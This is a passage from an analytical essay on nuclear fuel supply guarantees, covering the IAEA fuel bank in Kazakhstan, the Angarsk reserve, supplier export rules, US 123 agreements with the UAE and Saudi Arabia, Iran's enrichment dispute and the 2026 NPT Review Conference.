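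The British scheme covers a narrower risk. A company may be willing to enrich uranium for a customer, but its government may refuse the export licence, as the United States did in the Tarapur dispute. Under the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, the British government commits in advance not to block the exports if the customer meets the IAEA's conditions. This protects the buyer from a political decision in London but not from a breakdown at the enrichment plant. A physical reserve such as the American one can cover both risks, though its owner may still refuse to release the fuel.

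Russia gave up part of that discretion at Angarsk, a Siberian city with a large enrichment plant. According to the IAEA, Russia signed an agreement with the agency on 29 March 2010 to keep 120 tonnes of LEU there, worth about $250 million, and to pay for storage and safeguards. The buyer would pay the market price, and Russia would use the money to refill the reserve. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that the full 120 tonnes were in place by 1 December 2010. A commercial enrichment venture with foreign investors operates on the same site, but it is separate from the reserve and did not need the IAEA's approval, according to NTI.

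Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* describes how a delivery would work. The customer pays the IAEA in advance. Russia sends the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and immediately on to the customer, and the IAEA then pays Russia. Russia has authorised these transfers beforehand, so it has no contractual right to choose among eligible customers. But until the cylinders reach the port, they are Russian property on Russian soil, which might reasonably worry a customer in a dispute with Moscow.

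An IAEA bank would avoid this problem by giving the agency its own uranium, as Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. The first money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation. In September 2006 its co-chairmen, the former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer required IAEA members to contribute another $100 million and the Board to approve the bank within two years.

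The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge completed the sum in March 2009. Kuwait and the Emirates had no enrichment plants, so the donors included potential customers as well as suppliers. Getting the Board's approval took longer, and NTI extended its deadline three times.

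### Objections and votes

The strongest objection came from developing countries that feared a guarantee would be used to press them to give up enrichment. Both Bush's offer and the six-country plan had made fuel conditional on a country not pursuing it. Even an offer without that condition might have the same effect, since suppliers could become suspicious of a country that had assured fuel but still wanted an enrichment plant. Some opponents on the Board, including Argentina and Brazil, had enrichment programmes to protect, but Egypt and Malaysia, which had none, also objected.

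The Board usually decides by consensus, but in June 2009 it failed to agree on either the Russian reserve or the IAEA bank. Russia forced a vote on its own proposal that November. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight voted against, three abstained and one was absent. A Vienna-based diplomat told Horner that those who withheld support feared the arrangement could erode their rights under Article IV, although the resolution declared that it would not affect those rights. Some members also complained that they had too little time to consider the proposal.

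The plan for the IAEA bank responded more directly to developing countries' main fear, that they would lose the right to produce their own fuel. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes the November 2010 document, under which members' rights "shall remain intact", including the right to establish or expand their own fuel production. A country did not have to give up a national fuel cycle to be eligible, and the guarantee would add to existing rights. A US official attributed the document's tone to the preceding discussions.

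The answers to a related objection were weaker. Some members objected to discouraging any peaceful technology because of its "alleged" sensitivity. If enrichment counted as sensitive, a government could accept every country's right to it on paper while treating any country that used the right as a special risk. The IAEA's staff replied that the Board had long ago classed enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive technological areas" when setting conditions for technical aid. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president, defended the description by arguing that a future government might misuse a plant built for peaceful purposes, or that the technology might be passed on to a country that would misuse it.

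The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan did not vote.

According to Horner's country-by-country record, none of the eight countries that had opposed the Russian reserve at Angarsk voted for the second scheme. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. India and Kenya, which had abstained on Angarsk, voted in favour. The new wording, American lobbying and the longer time for discussion may have softened the opposition.

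India supported the bank but said in its explanation of vote that it wished to take part in such initiatives "as a supplier state". It was ineligible for the fuel because the bank serves only countries with full-scope safeguards, and the US official thought its nuclear programme was far too advanced to need such a reserve anyway. Pakistan was also ineligible and, unlike India, had no waiver. Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank* suggests that Pakistan refused to vote partly because it was excluded from nuclear trade.

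Iran, which was not on the Board at the time, called the bank "a new problem". Iran's enrichment programme had done much to revive interest in fuel guarantees, but the Board was examining suspicions about the country's past nuclear work, and Iran could not draw fuel from the bank unless that safeguards case was settled. Bush's proposal would at least have given Iran a choice in principle, although few in Tehran would have trusted the suppliers to keep their promises after the Eurodif affair.

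The supporters had not agreed on what the bank was for. The US official said that non-proliferation was most important to Washington, while some other governments saw the bank as an "insurance policy". Nunn presented it as an alternative to enrichment, but the text allowed a country to use the bank and also enrich uranium.

### The suppliers' rules of 2011

In June 2011, six months after the Board's vote, the NSG met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands and tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 1978 the guidelines had asked members to exercise restraint, without specifying which buyers could qualify. The revised guidelines kept that general rule and added minimum conditions. A buyer must:

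- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it;
- have no unresolved breach of its safeguards obligations before the IAEA's Board;
- follow the NSG's guidelines and operate effective export controls;
- give the supplier's government binding assurances about peaceful use, permanent safeguards and re-export;
- meet agreed standards of security and safety;
- have an Additional Protocol in force as well as full-scope safeguards, or, until it does, accept IAEA-approved safeguards that include a regional system of nuclear accounting.

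The last alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency and had not accepted the protocol.

The group also asked suppliers to avoid sharing the know-how for making centrifuges and, where possible, to sell enrichment equipment on "black box" terms, which let the buyer run it but not copy it. A country could therefore meet every condition and still not learn how to build its next plant. A supplier could also refuse to sell to that country, since the conditions are a minimum and the supplier may weigh other factors.

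These rules were fairer than Bush's proposal in that any NPT member could in principle meet the published conditions, whereas Bush would have excluded countries simply for starting late. India could not meet them because it was outside the treaty. The 2008 waiver had placed India under the same general restraint as other buyers, so Indian officials had reason to feel that the suppliers were taking back part of what they had granted.

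The new export rules did not strictly conflict with the Board's promise that fuel guarantees would leave members' rights intact, because a country's right to build an enrichment plant does not oblige others to sell it one. The NSG had been working from a near-final draft since November 2008, so the rules were not a response to the bank. But the legal distinction between building a plant and buying one had little practical value for a country without its own centrifuge engineers. The IAEA had assured it that accepting fuel would not affect its freedom to enrich, while suppliers were making it harder to do so. Developing countries outside the NSG had no vote on the change.

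### Uranium in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer to host the bank. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the north-eastern city of Oskemen, had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Negotiations over the terms lasted nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on the IAEA's demands and inexperience on both sides. He also criticises the agency's staff for not giving the Board detailed plans for the money and the purchase, and the donors for not insisting on them.

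The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. The agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), makes the IAEA the legal owner of the uranium and protects it from seizure, confiscation and any other interference by the authorities. Kazakh officials need the director general's consent to enter the storage facility, except for regulatory inspections and emergencies, though plant staff may enter to do their contracted work. Kazakhstan pays most of the storage costs and charges the agency one euro a year.

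The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. In May 2026, Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) still described Kazakhstan as the bank's host and reported that the country was willing to hold Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal.

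Even after the IAEA bought uranium for its bank, the supplier might still be able to block its release. Suppliers often attach conditions, known in the trade as "flags", that bind each later owner and can include a right to approve any transfer. ElBaradei said in 2009 that the IAEA would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the agency should ask for their consent before releasing uranium they had supplied, which would have restored the veto that the bank was meant to remove.

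The IAEA's staff resisted, but the model contract for recipients makes the uranium subject to whatever the agency must do to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium was mined or processed. Rauf cites an internal note from 2012 in which staff interpreted this clause narrowly, so that any eligible country could still receive the fuel. That interpretation favours buyers, but nobody has yet had to defend it against a supplier that objected to a particular delivery.

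In 2018 the IAEA ordered the uranium from the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom. Dalton's *First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational* (2019) calls this the largest single procurement in the agency's history. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, the day the bank officially began to operate, and Kazatomprom's 28 followed on 10 December. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, a Russian plant had enriched the Kazakh uranium, and the initial pledges came to $150 million, intended to cover the set-up and the estimated running costs until 2036.

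The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The quantity of fuel this provides can be estimated for a reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts. Suppose the reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity, runs 90% of the time, and gets 50,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium, a typical figure for fuel enriched to nearly 5%. Then:

Heat output = 1,000 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 3,030 megawatts

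Heat per year = 3,030 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 995,000 megawatt-days

Fuel per year = 995,000 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 20 tonnes

Running time = 90 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.5 years

The IAEA gives a lower figure, saying the stock could supply a large city with electricity for three years. Jawerth equates the stock with one full core for such a reactor, or with three refuellings, each replacing about a third of the core. Three refuellings would last three years if done yearly and four and a half years if done every 18 months. Uranium of lower enrichment would also yield less energy per tonne. The stock would therefore last one reactor roughly three to four and a half years, but it would last a country with ten such reactors only a few months.

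### How a country would draw on the bank

Maravia, an invented country, has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and no enrichment plant. It buys all its enriched uranium from one foreign company. That company's government bans further deliveries over a fishing rights dispute, so Maravia asks the fuel bank for about 30 tonnes, enough for one refuelling. The IAEA would judge the request against five criteria.

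The first condition is that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a power plant by affecting its availability or transfer. The export ban should qualify. A dispute over an unpaid bill probably would not, because Yukiya Amano, the director general who signed the host agreement, described the risk as an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption" in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*.

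Maravia must also be unable to obtain LEU on the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. Most requests would probably fail this condition, since another company would usually want the order. Maravia would meet it only if the other suppliers had no LEU to spare or had joined the ban.

The remaining three criteria concern safeguards. In its latest annual safeguards report, the IAEA must have concluded that Maravia has not diverted any declared nuclear material. The Board must not be considering any safeguards issue in Maravia. Maravia must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that will cover the uranium it receives. An ordinary NPT member with a clean record would meet all three criteria.

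The director general decides whether Maravia qualifies and keeps the Board informed, so the government that imposed the ban cannot vote the request down. If that government has a seat on the Board, though, it could try to put Maravia's eligibility in doubt by raising a safeguards question. Its chance of success would depend on whether other members took the question seriously.

Maravia then has to sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of replacing the uranium. At the value placed on the Angarsk reserve in 2010, about $2.1 million a tonne, 30 tonnes would cost some $62 million, not including the cost of making it into fuel. The bank protects a country from being refused supply, but the price could be much higher in a shortage severe enough to make the bank necessary.

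Under the agreement, Maravia may use the fuel only in the reactor that has lost its supply. It may not enrich the fuel further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent, and it must meet the agency's standards for safety and physical protection. The ban on further enrichment matters because, on Holdren's figures, 30 tonnes enriched to 5% could yield about 1,500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for some 60 implosion bombs, though Maravia has no plant that could do this. Rauf considers the conditions stricter than any national export controls or the NSG's guidelines, so a country that has lost its supplier through no fault of its own would face tougher terms than it did as an ordinary customer.

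After payment, staff at Ulba prepare about 20 cylinders for shipment. Maravia takes ownership at the plant, along with responsibility for transport and any accident on the way. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the train must cross Russia or China, and the IAEA has transit agreements with both. In the Russian agreement, signed in June 2015, Rosatom committed to letting the bank's uranium through without interference or tax. Orano's delivery to the bank took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train.

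Maravia still has no usable fuel, because a fabrication plant has to make the uranium into fuel rods designed for its reactor. The Azerbaijani news agency Trend pointed out in its report on the 2010 vote that neither the Russian reserve nor the IAEA bank guarantees this step. If the company that stopped the deliveries is also the only one that makes fuel assemblies for Maravia's reactor, the country may own 30 tonnes of uranium and still have to shut the reactor down.

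### What an unused reserve can do

As of late 2026, no country had been publicly reported to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) reports that the plant's operator said in August 2024 that nobody had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that an IAEA review team inspected the bank's safety and security in September 2025 and was satisfied with how it was working.

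The lack of requests does not by itself mean that the bank has failed, because the IAEA's staff designed it for rare use and the Board did not want it to compete with commercial suppliers. Rauf compares the three refuellings it could supply with the more than 380 that the market provides each year. The market also coped with a severe test when Russia, the largest supplier of enrichment, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Two and a half years later, no customer had needed the bank.

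A reserve can also be useful without releasing any fuel. A country with one reactor may be able to use it to replace the next few deliveries, which weakens a supplier's threat to cut them off. But this works only if both sides expect the IAEA to approve the request and a factory to make the fuel. The reserve is too small to matter much to countries with large nuclear programmes, for which enrichment at home makes the most economic sense.

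The bank is least likely to help a country that every supplier refuses to sell to, which is the case some governments worry about most. The most likely reason for such a refusal is a shared suspicion about the country's nuclear programme, and that suspicion will often have reached the Board and made the country ineligible. Suppliers would call this a sensible precaution, but a government that thinks the suspicion is politically motivated would see the same states that refused it fuel helping to decide whether it may use the bank.

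The bank has a better claim to legitimacy, in Hurd's sense, than earlier offers had. Developing countries sat on the Board that approved it and secured changes to the text. Gulf states helped pay for it, and an international agency rather than a supplier owns the uranium. A country could reasonably consider the arrangement fair even if it never expected to need the bank.

A country that voted for the fuel bank did not necessarily regard restrictions on enrichment as fair, because the bank's supporters had to state, to get it approved, that countries could use it without giving up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates made the clearest renunciation of the period in 2009, when it agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but the Board had not yet approved the bank, so the bank cannot explain that decision. Better evidence of the bank's influence would be a government that dropped a serious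 plan to enrich and cited the bank as a reason.

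## Different nuclear terms for different countries, 2009 to 2026

The Emirati renunciation of 2009 was part of a bilateral agreement with the United States. In most later bargains over nuclear access, governments also negotiated their own terms with suppliers, and countries with the same duties under the NPT got very different results.

### How a 123 agreement works

An American company cannot export a reactor or its fuel until the buyer's government has concluded an agreement with the United States under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The agreement allows US officials to license exports and sets conditions that continue to apply to the goods after export.

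An analysis by the Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine conditions in the law. Safeguards on whatever the United States supplies must last indefinitely, and a partner without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards. The partner may not put the goods to military use. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, or to pass it on. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand everything back.

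The president sends the agreement to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk. If it meets all nine conditions, it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. The president may waive a condition, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

None of the nine conditions requires a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether or to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites that hold no nuclear material and follow up signs of undeclared work. American negotiators have demanded these extra commitments from some countries but not others.

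The United Arab Emirates, which had no enrichment programme to dismantle, agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, terms that members of Congress came to call the "gold standard". In return, it could buy American nuclear technology, including components for the four reactors that South Korean companies built at Barakah. It also obtained a clause that lets it reopen the agreement if another country in the region gets better terms. In 2014, Taiwan accepted a similar ban, while Vietnam said only that it intended to rely on the international fuel market.

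Japan's agreement, in force since 1988, is far more generous. It lets Japan reprocess used fuel containing American material without asking for consent each time. South Korea had long resented the difference, and its own later agreement gave it a route to enriching uranium to below 20%, subject to a joint commission's approval. The Arms Control Association reports that President Donald Trump dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, and that the two governments are negotiating its scope. The United States will not provide the enrichment technology.

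| Country and arrangement | Access given | Enrichment and reprocessing | Inspection beyond full-scope safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 123 agreement of 2009 | American nuclear goods and technology | Renounces both | Additional Protocol | In force |
| Saudi Arabia, 123 agreement of 2026 | American nuclear goods and technology, and possibly an enrichment plant | Renounces neither; enrichment under the agreement needs a joint study and written consent | Extra inspection only at sites of US-Saudi co-operation | Signed; Senate declined to block it |
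| Japan, 123 agreement of 1988 | American nuclear goods and advance consent to reprocess | Renounces neither | Additional Protocol | In force |
| Iran, multilateral deal of 2015 (not a 123 agreement) | Relief from sanctions, and foreign fuel alongside its own enrichment | Enrichment up to 3.67%; no reprocessing for 15 years | Additional Protocol, until 2021 | US withdrew in 2018; Iran bars inspectors from bombed sites |

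### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused both of the extra commitments the United Arab Emirates had made. Marco Rubio had co-written a bill to require both when he was a senator, but in 2026, when he was secretary of state, he and the energy secretary sent Trump a memorandum on an agreement that included neither. The two countries' energy ministers signed the agreement in July, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

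The agreement does not itself authorise enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The two governments must first spend two years studying whether it would be commercially viable, and then agree in writing. Enrichment would start at no more than 5%, and a further study could raise the limit to 20%. The United States would not share centrifuge designs. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one option, in which Americans would build and run the plant so that Saudi staff have no direct access to the technology. It also cites a press report that, if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. Two letters that may settle such points remain classified.

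In place of the Additional Protocol, a separate safeguards agreement gives the IAEA more access to sites where the two countries co-operate. Inspectors can enter at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. But a uranium mine or mill that Saudi Arabia ran alone would apparently fall outside the agreement. If a visit does not resolve the agency's doubts, the agreement provides for consultation but not for access to other places. This arrangement could detect the diversion of American material quite well, but it is much less suited to finding a hidden plant. Iraq's secret programme had exposed the same weakness in earlier safeguards.

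Supplying an enrichment plant on these terms would also conflict with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines, which the United States had promoted, because Saudi Arabia has neither an Additional Protocol nor a regional system of nuclear accounting. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same "as soon as possible."

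Supporters argue that Russia or China would otherwise take the business and ask for fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear ties, and that Russia prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their lifetime. That reply is fair on enrichment but weaker on reactors, because Russian and Chinese companies have already submitted bids for them. The commercial case for the United States is also uncertain. The same commercial argument helped win support for the nuclear agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

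On 8 December 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement could therefore take effect by the middle of the month. But Trump had announced in July that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, but an official repeated the demand on the day of the vote, according to an Al Jazeera report republished as the Dominican Republic Post's *What happens next as Senate votes not to block US-Saudi nuclear deal?* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* reports that Trump had also written that there would be "no enrichment of material", although the agreement sets out how enrichment might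 begin. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says they could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

Saudi Arabia held out and won a possible route to enrichment, an option the Emirates had given up at the start. The Emirates did get working reactors in return, and the clause on better terms may now let them ask for what Saudi Arabia received. A renunciation with such a clause is secure only while the supplier holds every other country in the region to the same terms.

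### Iran's deal of 2015

Iran was the hardest case because it already had working centrifuges when it received the main offers of fuel. In 2005 and 2006 Russia proposed to enrich uranium for Iran through a joint venture on Russian soil, and European governments offered assured fuel supplies, but Iran kept its own enrichment plant.

In October 2009 the IAEA suggested a swap in which Iran would send about 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad, and Russia and France would provide fuel for a Tehran research reactor that makes medical isotopes. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own territory because it did not trust the others to deliver, and the plan lapsed. Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to accept a similar swap in May 2010. By then it had begun enriching uranium to 20%, and the United States and its partners went ahead with new sanctions at the United Nations.

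The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, allowed Iran both to enrich uranium and to receive foreign fuel. For 15 years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, exchanging any surplus for natural uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Russia would keep fuelling the power reactor at Bushehr, and the other parties would help Iran obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions.

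The limit on centrifuges shows what each side gained. A machine of that type does about 0.9 SWU of enrichment work a year. Holdren's figures for a large power reactor and an implosion bomb then give:

Permitted capacity = 5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 SWU a year

Share of one large reactor's needs = 4,550 ÷ 146,000 ≈ 3%

Work for one bomb = 25 kilograms × 202 SWU per kilogram = 5,050 SWU, or about 13 months at that capacity

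The permitted stock of enriched uranium would have shortened the 13 months, and practical difficulties would have lengthened them. American negotiators had wanted about a year's warning. Iran kept an enrichment industry and could tell its public that it had not given up a right, but the industry could not yet replace Russian fuel.

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that Iran had kept its enrichment plants. Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In May 2020 the United States also ended the sanctions waiver that had let foreign suppliers provide fuel for the Tehran reactor. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021, under a law passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol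 the next month.

Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond any ordinary civilian need. Pandey describes this as both a protest and a negotiating tactic. She cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in 2025. That amount could contain 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's "significant quantities".

### A consortium, a demand for zero and two wars

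When American and Iranian negotiators began talks through Oman in April 2025, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, but a day later he demanded that it eliminate enrichment. A regional consortium seemed to offer a compromise. Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and perhaps others would share an enrichment plant and its fuel, much as the IAEA's experts had suggested in 2005.

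The difficulty was where to put the enrichment plant. Iran was willing to admit foreign partners to enrichment on its own soil. According to press accounts, the American proposal of 31 May would have allowed some low-level enrichment in Iran at first, but Iran would have had to stop once the consortium could supply its fuel. The proposal therefore offered Iran fuel in exchange for giving up its enrichment plants. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected it on 4 June, arguing that power stations would be of little use if Iran had to ask the United States for their fuel.

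On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before negotiators were due to meet again, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the main enrichment plants, all of which had been under IAEA safeguards. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return, 30 days later, of the UN resolutions that had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China deny that those resolutions are back in force.

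Talks resumed early in 2026. Pandey notes that Oman's foreign minister reported significant progress less than 48 hours before the United States and Israel attacked again, on 28 February. A further round in Islamabad lasted more than 21 hours, but neither side changed its position on enrichment. By then the United States had softened its demand in one respect, as Trump was reportedly seeking a suspension of 15 to 20 years.

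In June the United States and Iran reached an interim accord. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that it waived sanctions without ending them permanently and called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Iran would do this on site under IAEA supervision, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), which lists oil exports and talks on a $300 billion reconstruction fund as benefits, but not reactor fuel. The accord left 60 days to settle the remaining issues. Liebergen's *Iran's uranium enrichment explained* (2026) reports that Iran was still saying that month that it would not give up enrichment.

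The 60 days would have ended in August. By mid-November Iran had still not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites, or let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the IAEA's Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

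The attacks did not cancel Iran's safeguards agreement, although Najafi had a point about how the inspections stopped. The longer Iran refuses inspections, the harder it will be to establish what happened to the uranium. The attacks may also have weakened the case for inspections in other countries. Governments accept safeguards partly to reassure others that their plants are peaceful, and Iran can now tell those governments that the presence of inspectors did not protect its plants.

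### Why fuel did not settle the dispute

Iran had reason to doubt any promise of fuel. It had received no uranium from Eurodif, and the United States had left the 2015 deal while Iran was keeping to it. The exchange would also have been unequal, because a supplier could stop deliveries within days, while Iran would need years to rebuild any centrifuges it dismantled.

But distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Russia was already fuelling Bushehr, which Iran's own plants were too small to supply. If secure electricity had been the main aim, a large stock of finished fuel stored in Iran would have served it better than centrifuges. Enrichment also gave the government an option to build a bomb, a source of national pride and something to bargain with. Fuel could not replace any of these, so even an offer that removed every worry about supply might have failed.

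Unequal treatment made the demand for zero enrichment harder for Iran to accept. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, do not face. The Saudi agreement strengthens that objection. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to be less willing to suspend enrichment for 15 or 20 years if Saudi Arabia, its rival, may have an enrichment plant within a few years. It also expects Iran to be less willing to accept an Additional Protocol that the United States did not require of Saudi Arabia. American officials can answer that Iran has a record of safeguards violations and Saudi Arabia does not. That would justify stricter inspection of Iran, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia should face less inspection than usual.

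The 2015 deal came closest to a settlement because it let Iran keep some enrichment. Whether it would have lasted is unknown. Its limits were temporary, and Iran might have expanded enrichment quickly when they ended. But Iran was observing them when the United States withdrew, and no later American demand for zero enrichment has led to agreed limits that Iran observed.

### The Review Conference of 2026

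Members of the NPT disagreed about access to nuclear technology at their eleventh review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, between the second attack on Iran and the interim accord. In a working paper quoted by Pandey, the Non-Aligned states claim that every member has a "sovereign right to define its national energy policies including fuel-cycle policies", which covers the choice to enrich. They also regard many export controls as politically motivated.

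Iran argued in its paper that the right to peaceful nuclear energy must be free of "any condition or discrimination" and extends to enrichment and reprocessing. It cited the final documents of earlier review conferences, which help its case because the 2010 conference agreed to respect each country's fuel-cycle choices. But the treaty makes the right conditional on obeying the ban on nuclear weapons, so Iran's claim to an unconditional right went beyond the treaty's text.

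The Vienna Group of Ten, which now has eleven members, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden, had set out a different view for the conference's preparatory committee. Its paper *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024) acknowledges the right to peaceful use but makes compliance with the treaty a precondition for co-operation. It describes export controls as "central to enabling cooperation" and urges all suppliers to require an Additional Protocol for new sales. Two months after the conference, the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that did not include this requirement.

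American diplomats have argued since at least 2005 that the right is not unconditional. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference in New York, they concentrated on Iran. On the first day, they objected when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran for one of the largely ceremonial vice-presidencies, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early and cut it from 13 pages to eight. The final version kept a section on peaceful uses. It also kept general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities but dropped passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station and North Korea. The disarmament section changed the most, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

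The draft would also have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Members would thus have endorsed both the 2010 language on fuel-cycle choices and the 1995 principles on full-scope safeguards and transparent export controls. That endorsement would have renewed the old compromise on access without settling whether suppliers must share enrichment technology.

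#### The paragraph on Iran

Early drafts discussed Iran's breaches of safeguards and the attacks on its plants at length. The last draft reduced this to one paragraph, in brackets to show that it was not yet agreed. The paragraph expressed concern about non-compliance and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

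The treaty already barred Iran, as a member without nuclear weapons, from acquiring them, so the sentence added no legal duty. But it singled out Iran in a document that no longer mentioned the two countries that had bombed Iran.

Viet withheld the draft, saying that no single state had blocked it and that he wanted to remain neutral. He could have put it forward and made any state that opposed it object in public. The rules of procedure, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also allow a two-thirds vote after a delay of 48 hours, once efforts at consensus have failed.

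The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after 2015 and 2022. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more weight on American insistence on the wording. The dispute over Iran was the immediate obstacle, but Elbahtimy, who followed the final day in New York, thinks other disagreements could also have prevented agreement on the text (*The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). He found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the text was adopted, because the nuclear powers had removed so much on disarmament.

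#### What members still supported

The members neither rejected nor adopted the draft's section on peaceful uses, so it has no standing as an agreed text. The treaty and the decisions of earlier conferences remain in place. Throughout the four weeks, governments expressed support for non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use under safeguards. Even Iran, where legislators had reportedly introduced a bill in March to leave the treaty, argued its case as a member claiming a right under Article IV.

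On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused to separate them from the rest of the package. Members agreed to meet again in New York in 2031, with preparatory sessions from 2028. A proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold the conference a year earlier did not win enough support.

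## Evidence on whether access made the nuclear controls acceptable

Governments that could not agree about Iran in May 2026 still declared their support for the NPT. Diplomats often explain that support as one side of a bargain, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. An introduction to a set of historians' articles on H-Diplo, an academic discussion network, calls this a "simple but powerful story about bargains" and welcomes the articles for challenging it. As an account of why countries put up with export controls, the story needs four things to be true:

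1. The countries subject to the controls valued access to nuclear technology.
2. Access moved them to join the treaty or to stay in it.
3. As members, they came to accept the suppliers' controls.
4. They would not have accepted the controls otherwise.

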